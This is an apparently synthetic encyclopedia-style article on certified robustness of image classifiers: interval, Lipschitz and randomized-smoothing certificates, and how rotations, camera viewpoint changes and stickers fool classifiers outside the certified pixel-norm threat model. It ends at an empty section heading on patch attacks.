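# Certified-robust classifiers fooled by perturbations outside the certified threat model

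## What a robustness certificate proves and how it is computed

A certified-robust classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs, usually images, into classes. For a given image, it comes with a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a stated size will alter the model's answer. Researchers began building these classifiers in the late 2010s, after many other defences against manipulated images had failed. Certified models now exist for handwritten digits, thumbnail photographs and full-size photographs, though the results for full-size photographs are much weaker.

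The proofs cover a narrow class of changes, because almost all of them measure the size of a change pixel by pixel. A rotated photograph or a road sign with a sticker on it differs from the original in many pixels, or by a lot in a few, so it usually lies far outside the region the proof covers, even though a person would easily recognize it. A certified classifier can therefore misclassify an altered image even when its certificate is correct.

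### Why defences without proofs kept failing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. In the standard example, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. An attacker with access to the network can find such noise using projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker uses gradients to compute which small change to the pixels most increases the network's error, takes a step in that direction, pulls the image back if it has moved too far from the original, and repeats.

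The obvious defence is adversarial training, which runs the attack during training and teaches the network the right answer on the altered images. This helps against that attack, but attackers have tended to find new ones, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position*, a paper sceptical of the security value of certificates. When adversarial training dealt with single-step attacks, attackers moved to multi-step ones. Defensive distillation, in which a network learns from the softened outputs of another, countered those until a stronger attack broke it too.

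Passing a test against a known attack is weak evidence of robustness. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small network and an image of a handwritten eight, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no image that the network misclassified, but an exhaustive search of the same region found one that the network classified as a two.

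An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, since it might have missed a more damaging change. A certificate instead puts an upper bound on the damage that any change in the region could do. If the classifier's answer stays the same even at that bound, no attack within the region can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### The definitions

A classifier F takes an input x, here a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a class. A threat model is the set of changes an attacker is assumed to be able to make. It usually includes every change up to some size, measured by an Lp norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of pixels that change. If an attacker brightens four pixels of a greyscale image by 0.1 each, the change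 has L-infinity size 0.1, L2 size 0.2 and L0 size 4.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, set out the formal property. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

A certifier is a procedure that tries to prove that a classifier's prediction is the same for every input within distance ε of a given input x. It is sound if it never certifies an input for which this property fails. A certificate is the proof for one input. The largest ε for which the proof succeeds is the certified radius at x, and the certified ball is the set of all inputs within that distance of x.

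The definition compares F's outputs with each other and not with the correct labels, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" is locally robust everywhere, at any radius. Benchmarks therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's prediction matches the dataset label and is certified robust at a given radius. Some papers instead report the complement, called verified error. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten equally common classes, the always-cat classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius.

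The true label of an input is the label that people assign to it as it now looks. For an unmodified test image, it normally matches the dataset label. Changing the image can make the two labels differ, but certified accuracy does not reflect this difference because it uses only the dataset label of the original image.

Deciding local robustness exactly is NP-complete for neural networks, so the known exact methods take time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations. Most certifiers in use are incomplete, meaning that they sometimes fail to certify an input at which the classifier is robust, so a missing certificate does not prove that an adversarial example exists.

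### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel with a range of values and does the network's arithmetic on ranges. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, and the layer multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds b, the outputs have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The method applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, to both ends of each range. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

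A network that classifies two-pixel images as A or B illustrates the method. It has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its margin, the score of A minus the score of B, is 2h − 0.5. The network predicts A when the margin is positive. At the input (0.8, 0.2), h is 0.6 and the margin is 0.7.

With an L-infinity change of up to 0.1, the first pixel lies in [0.7, 0.9] and the second in [0.1, 0.3]. Their difference lies in [0.4, 0.8], which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the margin lies in [0.3, 1.1]. That range is entirely positive, so the prediction is certified. With a change of up to 0.2, the pixels lie in [0.6, 1.0] and [0.0, 0.4], the difference in [0.2, 1.0] and the margin in [−0.1, 1.5]. This range includes negative values, so the prediction cannot be certified. In this case an allowed change does alter the prediction, because at (0.6, 0.4) the margin is −0.1 and the network predicts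 B. For a change of up to ε, the lower end of the margin's range is 0.7 − 4ε, which reaches zero at the certified radius, ε = 0.175.

Interval bounds are rarely this exact in a real network. Suppose a designer writes the same function with two identical hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and the margin 3h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. With an input change of up to 0.1, each unit lies in [0.4, 0.8]. The two units are always equal, but interval arithmetic combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ and gives a lower bound of 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1. It therefore cannot certify the input, even though the function's true minimum is still 0.3.

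*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposed CROWN-IBP, which recovers some of the tightness that interval bounds lose. A forward pass with intervals finds the range of each hidden unit. A backward pass then starts from the margin, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines valid over its range, and substitutes back layer by layer until the bound on the margin is a linear function of the pixels. In the example with the duplicated unit, both units stay positive over the whole box, so each ReLU is a straight line and the margin simplifies to 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5. Its minimum over the box returns to 0.3, so the input is certified again. On CIFAR-10, with L-infinity changes of 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file), Zhang and colleagues reached a verified error of 66.94%, or about 33% certified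 accuracy. Gowal and colleagues had reported a verified error of 67.96% with intervals alone.

Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the proof method. A tighter proof method does not always certify more images, because networks adapt during training to the bound used to train them. Zhang and colleagues used interval bounds to train a small network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, then verified it with three methods at an L-infinity perturbation size of 0.3. The verified error was 10.68% with interval bounds, 65.26% with CROWN's linear bounds and 97.77% with an older linear method.

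The crude interval bound is still used in training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training on tighter relaxations consistently gives worse results, which earlier work attributes to a training objective that is discontinuous and hard to optimise. The paper's method, AD-CERT, minimises a weighted sum of two losses. One comes from a PGD attack, where the network learns to match an adversarially trained teacher, and the other comes from interval bounds. The weighted sum is not a bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

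### Lipschitz bounds

A second way to compute a certificate uses the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the margin at x is m, and its Lipschitz constant is at most K, then no change shorter than m/K can bring the margin down to zero, so m/K is a certified radius. In the two-pixel network, the difference x₁ − x₂ changes by at most √2 per unit of L2 length, the ReLU does not increase this, and the factor of 2 brings K to 2√2, or about 2.83. The certified L2 radius is 0.7/2.83, or about 0.25. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relation between margin and Lipschitz constant to build a training procedure that needs little enough computation for large networks. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but it is often so large that the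 certified radius is too small to be useful. The product stays tight if every weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, therefore build their entire network from orthogonal matrices and other operations that never increase distances. Certifying an image then takes one ordinary pass and is deterministic, but the network is much more limited in what it can compute.

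### Randomized smoothing

Interval and Lipschitz certificates need a network designed or trained for the purpose. Randomized smoothing makes no assumption about the base network and certifies a new, smoothed classifier built from it. The user picks a noise level σ, makes many copies of the input x with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and records the base network's answer on each copy. The smoothed classifier's answer at x is the class that the base network would return most often over infinitely many noisy copies.

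Cohen and colleagues proved the radius that most of the field now uses. If the winning class has a share of at least p of the votes, with p above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every change of L2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, a bound of p = 0.90 gives R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and p = 0.99 gives R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

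The proof finds the worst-case base classifier, the one that loses the most votes when the attacker moves the image by δ, among all those that give the winning class a share p around x. This classifier's boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to δ. In this worst case the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, an attacker who moves the image by 0.4 leaves the winning class with at least 68% of the votes. The result can also be seen as a Lipschitz certificate, since Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of x, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base network.

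Cohen and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x but a smoothed answer that flips under that change. Vote shares alone can therefore certify only an L2 ball under Gaussian smoothing, and no better analysis of the same votes could extend that region to cover rotations, for example.

Finding the exact vote share would require infinitely many noisy copies, so the certificate relies on a sample. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact statistical lower limit on that class's true share. If about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes go to the winner, the bound is 0.90. Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability, the chance of returning too large a radius, to at most 0.001 per image,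 which allows about ten false certificates on average over a test set of 10,000 images. When the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains, and an abstention does not count towards certified accuracy.

Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on the winning class's share is slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Prediction without a certificate needs fewer noisy copies, but it can also abstain. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise this rate by altering images so that the vote is nearly tied.

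Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, describe a variant that also uses the runner-up's share q, with R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). It can certify an image even when no class has a majority. For example, with σ = 0.5, shares of 0.45 and 0.20 give a radius of 0.18. This variant requires several estimates to hold at once, and Delattre and colleagues found that earlier work had divided the permitted error among these estimates incorrectly, so its stated confidence did not hold.

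The main practical objection is the computation required. Using Cohen and colleagues' timings, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Their own method trains a second network to predict the vote shares in a single pass and comes within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy obtained by sampling. Its guarantee assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as a calibration set, but inputs chosen by an attacker may not.

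### Converting between norms

A radius means little without its norm. For an image with d values,

L-infinity size ≤ L2 size ≤ √d × L-infinity size.

The right-hand inequality is an equality when every value changes by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees safety against L-infinity changes only up to 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or about 2.3/255. Covering every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 would require an L2 radius of 1.74.

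The conversion gives a smaller guarantee for larger images. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to changes of only about a third of one brightness step if every value can change. The same radius covers larger changes if they are concentrated in fewer values. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 could change one pixel by 255 steps, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

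### What certified models reach in 2026

The LipNeXt results of Hu and colleagues are a good reference point for certificates that do not depend on chance. All figures are percentages, and the radii are in the L2 norm.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
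| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, model for the small radius | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, model for the large radius | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

The two ImageNet rows are separate models of two billion parameters each, so neither model achieves both the 57.0% and the 22.4%. The radii are also smaller than they look. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 36/255 covers a change of only about 0.65 of a brightness step in each color value if the change is spread evenly over the whole image.

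Smoothing still does better on ImageNet at large radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of a 500-image sample at radius 1, with 57% accuracy without an attack. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong and took 110 seconds to compute.

Two papers from May 2026 claim further progress, but their results need careful reading. One of them, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, reports 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.75, 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, and 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at 2.0 with σ = 0.25. This last radius is eight standard deviations, which the standard smoothing formula could certify only with roughly 10¹⁶ unanimous samples, so the figure's validity must depend on some further argument.

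In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) claim L2 certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that matches or comes close to the best so far. They pass each image through a large pretrained encoder, certify a simple classifier on the encoder's output, and convert the certified radius to pixel space using a local Lipschitz bound on the encoder. This proves robustness only if the bound holds everywhere in the ball, and Cohen and colleagues describe computing such local bounds as intractable for neural networks in general.

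Melis and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks on several L-infinity benchmarks. But SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, scores higher on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits that setting from its comparison of ReLU methods on the grounds that Lipschitz-based methods are the undisputed leaders there.

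### Three ways for a certified classifier to fail

The proof may be false because verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that refute the robustness claims of a complete verifier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a toy network with weights so small that an earlier certifier rounds its Lipschitz bound to zero, even though tiny changes around an input of zero change the network's answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that even a sound verifier usually proves robustness for an idealised full-precision network, which differs slightly from the one that runs on the deployed hardware. More careful arithmetic can remove these errors in the mathematics or its execution, but the other two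 failures can occur even when the proof is correct.

An attack may lie outside the certified ball. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many of its pixel values, often by a lot, so the rotated image is far from the original in both L2 and L-infinity distance, and the certificate does not apply to it. If the classifier mislabels the rotated image, the result is an ordinary sensitivity-based adversarial example, in which the predicted label changes but the true label does not. The rotated image may even receive its own certificate for the wrong class. Mangal and colleagues, who defend research on Lp certificates, acknowledge the complaint that real attackers need not stay inside a norm ball. They argue that resistance to small changes within the ball is a minimal requirement for models used where security matters.

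The certified ball may also contain images with a different true label. For example, an attacker might add or erase a stroke so that people read a handwritten digit as a different one, while the image stays inside the ball. The certificate then guarantees that the classifier will keep giving the original label, which is now wrong. Researchers call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. Enlarging the certified radius covers more distant attacks, but it can also bring more of these examples into the ball.

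## Rotations, shifts and changes of viewpoint

In a 28 by 28 greyscale image, the size of an MNIST digit, with a black left half (0) and a white right half (1), moving the edge one pixel to the right turns a column of 28 pixels from white to black. Each of these pixels changes by 1, so the change has L-infinity size 1 and L2 size √28, or about 5.3. A person still sees the same picture. If the image instead consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting it one pixel to the right changes all 784 pixels by 1. The L2 size is then 28, the greatest distance possible between two images of this size.

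No Lp certificate could be large enough to cover all such shifts. A uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, lies within L-infinity distance 0.5 and L2 distance 14 of every 28 by 28 image. A classifier with certificates of either radius for both a one and a seven would have to give the grey image both labels, so no proof method can certify images of two different classes at those radii.

This argument does not apply to the L2 size of 5.3, but that size is still far beyond current practice. Sampling limits the radius that randomized smoothing can certify to about 3.8σ, so reaching 5.3 would require a unanimous vote and a noise level σ of about 1.4, which is more than the whole range from black to white. CIFAR-10 images have 32 rows and three colours, so shifting a black-and-white edge by one pixel changes 96 values and has L2 size 9.8. A shift by a fraction of a pixel blends neighbouring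 columns and changes each value by that fraction. The smallest L2 radius in the LipNeXt results, 36/255, therefore covers a shift of this edge by about 0.014 of a pixel.

### Attacks that move the image

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) measured how much small rotations and shifts reduce accuracy. Rotations went up to 30°, and shifts went up to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. The paper tested each image in all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts. The last column below gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly in every combination.

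| Dataset | Training | Unmodified images | One random movement | Worst of 775 movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST | L-infinity adversarial | 98.7 | 88.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity adversarial | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |

Adversarial training against pixel noise gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and it made the MNIST network more vulnerable to them. The extra weakness on MNIST came from shifts. Under the worst shift alone, the adversarially trained network had 34.1% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the standard network. The two did about equally well under rotation alone.

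The attack needs no knowledge of the network's internals, and a gradient attack does worse. On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps left the standard network with 62.7% accuracy, whereas picking the worst of ten random movements reduced it to 20.1%. The network's error, plotted against angle and shift, has many small peaks, and gradient steps get stuck on them. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing left the frame, the standard CIFAR-10 network still fell to 6.6%, so the drop in accuracy does not come from cutting off the corners of the image.

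They also found a partial defence. They trained each network on the worst of ten random movements of each image, then classified test images by majority vote over several random movements. Accuracy on the grid rose to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. These figures are not certificates, because a grid search does not test the angles between grid points.

An attack can also bend an image by moving each pixel separately. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) gave each pixel its own small displacement and used gradients to find displacements that fool the network. The attack minimises the differences between neighbouring pixels' displacements so that the image bends smoothly, but it doesn't limit the Lp size of the change. Xiao and colleagues therefore expected adversarial training against pixel noise to work less well as a defence.

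Engstrom and colleagues did not test certified classifiers, and by their account Xiao and colleagues attacked standard and adversarially trained ones. The results apply to certified models only by analogy, since a certified model could still handle rotations well even though its certificate does not cover them.

One small comparison suggests that robustness to pixel noise does not bring robustness to rotation. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, searched for the smallest rotation that makes a network assign a digit to a randomly chosen wrong class. The rotations they found averaged 51.4° for a standard MNIST network and 46.0° for an L-infinity adversarially trained network of the same design.

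### The trade-off with pixel robustness

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) argue that the two kinds of robustness trade off against each other. They prove it for an artificial dataset with two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p, and d weak features. The t-th weak feature is normally distributed with mean 2cₜy/√d and standard deviation 1, where the signs cₜ form a fixed pattern of +1 and −1. A rotation shifts the weak features cyclically and leaves x₀ in place, much as rotating an image leaves its central pixel in place.

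The theorem states that if a classifier is right on at least a share 1 − η of inputs under the pixel attack, its accuracy on randomly rotated inputs is at most

ηp/(1 − p).

The attacker may change each feature by up to 4/√d, which is small compared with the noise when d is large. Each weak feature has a mean of either 2/√d or −2/√d, so this change is just enough to turn one mean into the other. The attacker can therefore give an unrotated input of one class the weak features of a rotated input of the other class. Only x₀ then distinguishes the two, and it is unreliable, so a classifier that resists the attack must misclassify many rotated inputs. With p = 0.6, for example, a classifier with 90% accuracy on rotated inputs can have at most 40% accuracy under the pixel attack.

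This conclusion depends heavily on the construction, in which only one feature survives rotation and the attacker has exactly the budget needed to reverse all the others. Photographs may contain many features that survive both rotation and noise, a case the theorem does not cover.

Kamath and colleagues also ran experiments with uncertified networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They trained networks on randomly rotated images, raising the maximum angle from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. They measured how often the predicted label of a test image stayed the same after a random rotation and, separately, after a PGD attack. Training with larger rotations made the networks steadily more stable under rotation and less stable under PGD. Adversarial training with larger pixel changes improved stability under PGD and reduced it under rotation.

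Networks trained on one kind of change and then the other lost the first kind of robustness as they gained the second. Kamath and colleagues got a better balance by combining random rotations with pixel attacks and making both gradually harder, so at least part of the trade-off comes from the training procedure.

A network's architecture also affects its robustness. In a rotation-equivariant network, rotating the input changes each layer's output correspondingly. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such networks significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that networks combining rotation- and scale-equivariant layers are also more accurate under adversarial attack than standard ones, without adversarial training. This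 result is compatible with that of Kamath and colleagues, who found that equivariant networks lose pixel robustness when their training images include larger rotations, but it suggests that building in the symmetry need not reduce pixel robustness the way training on rotated images does.

### Bounding pixel values over a range of angles

A certificate for movement has to cover every movement in a stated range. Shifts by whole pixels are easy to certify because there are finitely many, so a computer can check them all. Mohapatra and colleagues did this in about a second or less on small networks. Rotations are harder because an angle can take infinitely many values. An attack that fails at 30° and at 30.00009° might still succeed somewhere in between.

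One approach is to find the lowest and highest value each pixel takes over the range of angles and give these limits to an ordinary L-infinity verifier. The limits are valid but usually much too wide, because the verifier lets every pixel vary independently. For example, as the stripes in the striped image move by anything from zero to one pixel, every pixel passes through all values from 0 to 1, so the limits allow every possible 28 by 28 image.

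Mohapatra and colleagues account for how pixels change together under rotation by adding the rotation as an extra layer in front of the network. The combined network takes only the angle as input, and existing verifiers can handle it. But one pass over the whole range of angles certified an average of only 0.63° on an MNIST network and 0.006° on a CIFAR-10 network. This is partly because a verifier that uses linear bounds must also certify all blends of the images it covers, and a blend of widely separated rotations can look like a different class. Splitting the range into half-degree intervals, and each interval into a hundred pieces, raised the averages to 46.2° and 14.8°.

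DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, bounds each pixel's value with linear functions of the angle instead of constants. These bounds capture how pixels change together, such as when one brightens as its neighbour darkens. The method computes the pixel's value at a sample of angles, solves a linear program to find lines that fit closely above and below, and then allows for the angles between samples. Batten and colleagues (2024) refined this by using several line segments per pixel. Both methods give deterministic certificates, but only for two-dimensional transformations such as rotation, scaling and shearing.

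### Smoothing over movements, and the interpolation problem

Randomized smoothing can use random movements instead of pixel noise. *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) classifies many randomly shifted copies of an image and takes the majority answer. A shift of 3 pixels followed by a shift of 2 is a single shift of 5, so an attacker who first moves the image by 3 pixels only moves the average position of the random copies by 3. The proof by Cohen and colleagues then applies, with the two numbers that describe a shift in place of hundreds or thousands of pixel values. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 10 pixels and the winning class gets 90% of the votes, the certificate covers shifts of up to 12.8 pixels, however large the Lp distance.

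With this method, Li and colleagues certified 80.8% of CIFAR-10 images against shifts of up to 20 pixels and 50.0% of ImageNet images against shifts of up to 100 pixels. They filled the gap that a shift leaves at the border with a reflection of the image. The method also works for changes of brightness, since adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3.

This argument fails for rotation. Most pixels of a rotated image correspond to points between four pixels of the original, so the software blends those four values (bilinear interpolation). Two 15° rotations blend the image twice, so the result differs slightly from a single 30° rotation, which blends it once. The proof requires the classifier's random rotations of the attacker's image to be the same images as rotations of the original, but they differ because the software has already blended the attacker's image once.

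Li and colleagues therefore return to ordinary pixel noise and use many small L2 certificates to cover the whole range of angles.

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles in the range and rotate the image to each of them.
2. Smooth the classifier with Gaussian pixel noise at each rotated copy, and compute the certified L2 radius there. Call the smallest of these radii R.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the L2 distance from the image at any angle in the range to the nearest rotated copy.
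4. If every copy receives the same label and M is less than R, the label holds for every angle in the range.

The black-and-white edge shows why this can succeed. Turning it by 1° about its centre changes the image by about 0.75 in L2 distance, more than many certificates cover. Turning it by 0.05° changes the image by only about 0.04. If the copies are 0.1° apart, every angle from −30° to 30° is within 0.05° of a copy, so 601 certificates with radii just above 0.04 would cover the whole range.

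The third step also has to deal with infinitely many angles. The method computes the squared distance to a copy at a second, finer set of angles between each pair of neighbouring copies. It also uses a constant L, the most that this squared distance can change per degree. If the squared distance is u at one fine angle and v at the next, h degrees away, it is at most (u + v)/2 + Lh anywhere between them. These distance calculations are fast because they need only image arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, with 556 copies and 200 fine angles per gap, they took under two seconds per image on ten parallel processes. Running the network takes the most computation because each copy may need up to 10,000 noisy samples, so the procedure stops at the first copy that fails.

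Li and colleagues tested 500 images per dataset. The table gives their rotation results, in percent, alongside DeepG's. The last two columns show accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, for the smoothed model and for an undefended one.

| Dataset and range | TSS, certified | DeepG, certified | TSS under attack | Undefended under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 97.4 | at most 85.8 (±30° only) | 98.2 | 11.0 |
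| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 70.6 | 62.5 | 76.4 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 63.6 | 10.6 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 30.4 | – | 37.8 | 37.0 |

TSS achieved certified accuracies of 97.2% on MNIST, 58.8% on CIFAR-10 and 26.4% on ImageNet against enlarging or shrinking the image by up to 30%.

On the two small datasets, the certified model is also much harder to fool in practice, at least with wide rotations. On ImageNet, its robustness is proven, but it has hardly any extra accuracy under attack. When the attack changes the scale of ImageNet images, the certified model is less accurate than the undefended one (36.4% against 49.8%), because the undefended model starts from a much higher accuracy on unmodified images.

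A TSS certificate also assumes that the attacker performs the stated transformation. In the rotation tests, this transformation rotates the image about its centre with bilinear interpolation, and the method then blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. Li and colleagues can allow for slight deviations by adding a small L2 budget, but smooth warps like those Xiao and colleagues use would generally fall outside the certificate.

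A network whose output provably did not change under rotation would be certified for all angles, not just a limited range. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) points out that training on rotated images can never guarantee this, while a suitable architecture can. The guarantee is exact for point clouds, which are lists of coordinates such as those a laser scanner records, because they can be rotated without interpolation. For ordinary images, interpolation again makes the guarantee only approximate.

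*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) uses a classifier's invariances to extend Lp certificates for point clouds. If the classifier ignores rotation and an L2 ball around the input is certified, every rotated copy of that ball is certified too. If the classifier ignores shifts, only the part of a change that remains after subtracting the average displacement counts against the radius, so moving all the points by the same amount doesn't count at all.

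### Changes of viewpoint

When a camera turns or moves, the image changes in ways that a flat rotation cannot reproduce. For example, the far side of a road sign shrinks while the near side grows. If the scene is a flat surface, a formula called a homography describes exactly where each point of the first view appears in the second. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Batten and colleagues to build certificates for these changes.

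For a sideways turn of the camera by an angle ψ, a pixel that lies x columns from the centre takes its value from column

f tan(ψ + arctan(x/f))

of the original image, also counted from the centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. Its row changes as well. The tangent becomes infinite when the angle in the brackets reaches 90°, which would break the proof, but in the tests this would have required a turn of at least 72°.

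The method samples the pixel's value at several angles within the permitted range and fits straight lines just below and just above the samples. It then uses a limit on how fast the true curve can change to calculate the furthest the curve could cross each line, and moves the line outwards by that amount so that it is valid for every angle in the range. A verifier called VENUS uses the lines for all the pixels to try to prove that the network's answer stays the same.

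Durand and colleagues applied this to networks from VNN-COMP, a competition for tools that verify neural networks, mostly against Lp changes. Some of these networks had PGD training. This is probably the closest published test of whether networks used for Lp verification are robust to movement. The table gives the percentage of images, out of 100 per dataset, on which the verifier could prove the network robust. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

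| Change of camera | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Shift along x, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Shift along y, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Shift along z, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Durand and colleagues report that the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were less robust to pitch, yaw and shifts along x and z than to the Lp perturbations in the competition. The networks were more robust to roll and shifts along y, probably because these amount to two-dimensional rotation and shearing, which training images often include. The zeros for traffic signs are harder to interpret because the verifier ran out of time in 178 of those cases. The traffic-sign networks are also known to be fragile under simple Lp attacks.

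On MNIST, the share of images that the verifier proved robust fell from 76% for a yaw of up to 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. Durand and colleagues also tested a network that detects whether a runway is visible to an approaching aircraft. They certified 16% of its test images against camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% against rotations of 1°, but the network had not been trained for robustness.

These proofs assume a known lens and a flat scene in which nothing blocks the view as the camera moves. The scene doesn't have to be flat if the camera only turns about its own centre, because all objects along a line of sight then move together in the image. The tests also varied one quantity at a time, while a real camera can turn and move at once. For scenes with depth, Hanjiang Hu and colleagues developed smoothing certificates for camera motion, but these require a three-dimensional point cloud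 of the scene.

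## Patches, stickers and other local changes

A sticker can completely change a small part of an image, whereas a camera movement changes most of the pixels, often by moderate amounts. Researchers model stickers as patch attacks, in which the attacker can give any values to the pixels inside a small region, usually a square, but cannot change the pixels outside it. The attacker can place the region anywhere, even over the object that the network is meant to recognise.

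In 2017, Brown and colleagues designed a patch that an attacker can stick on any object to make a network misclassify it. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign so that a network classified it as a different sign, such as a speed limit sign. Most people would see such stickers as vandalism and still read the sign correctly, so the true label does not change.

### How far a patch moves an image

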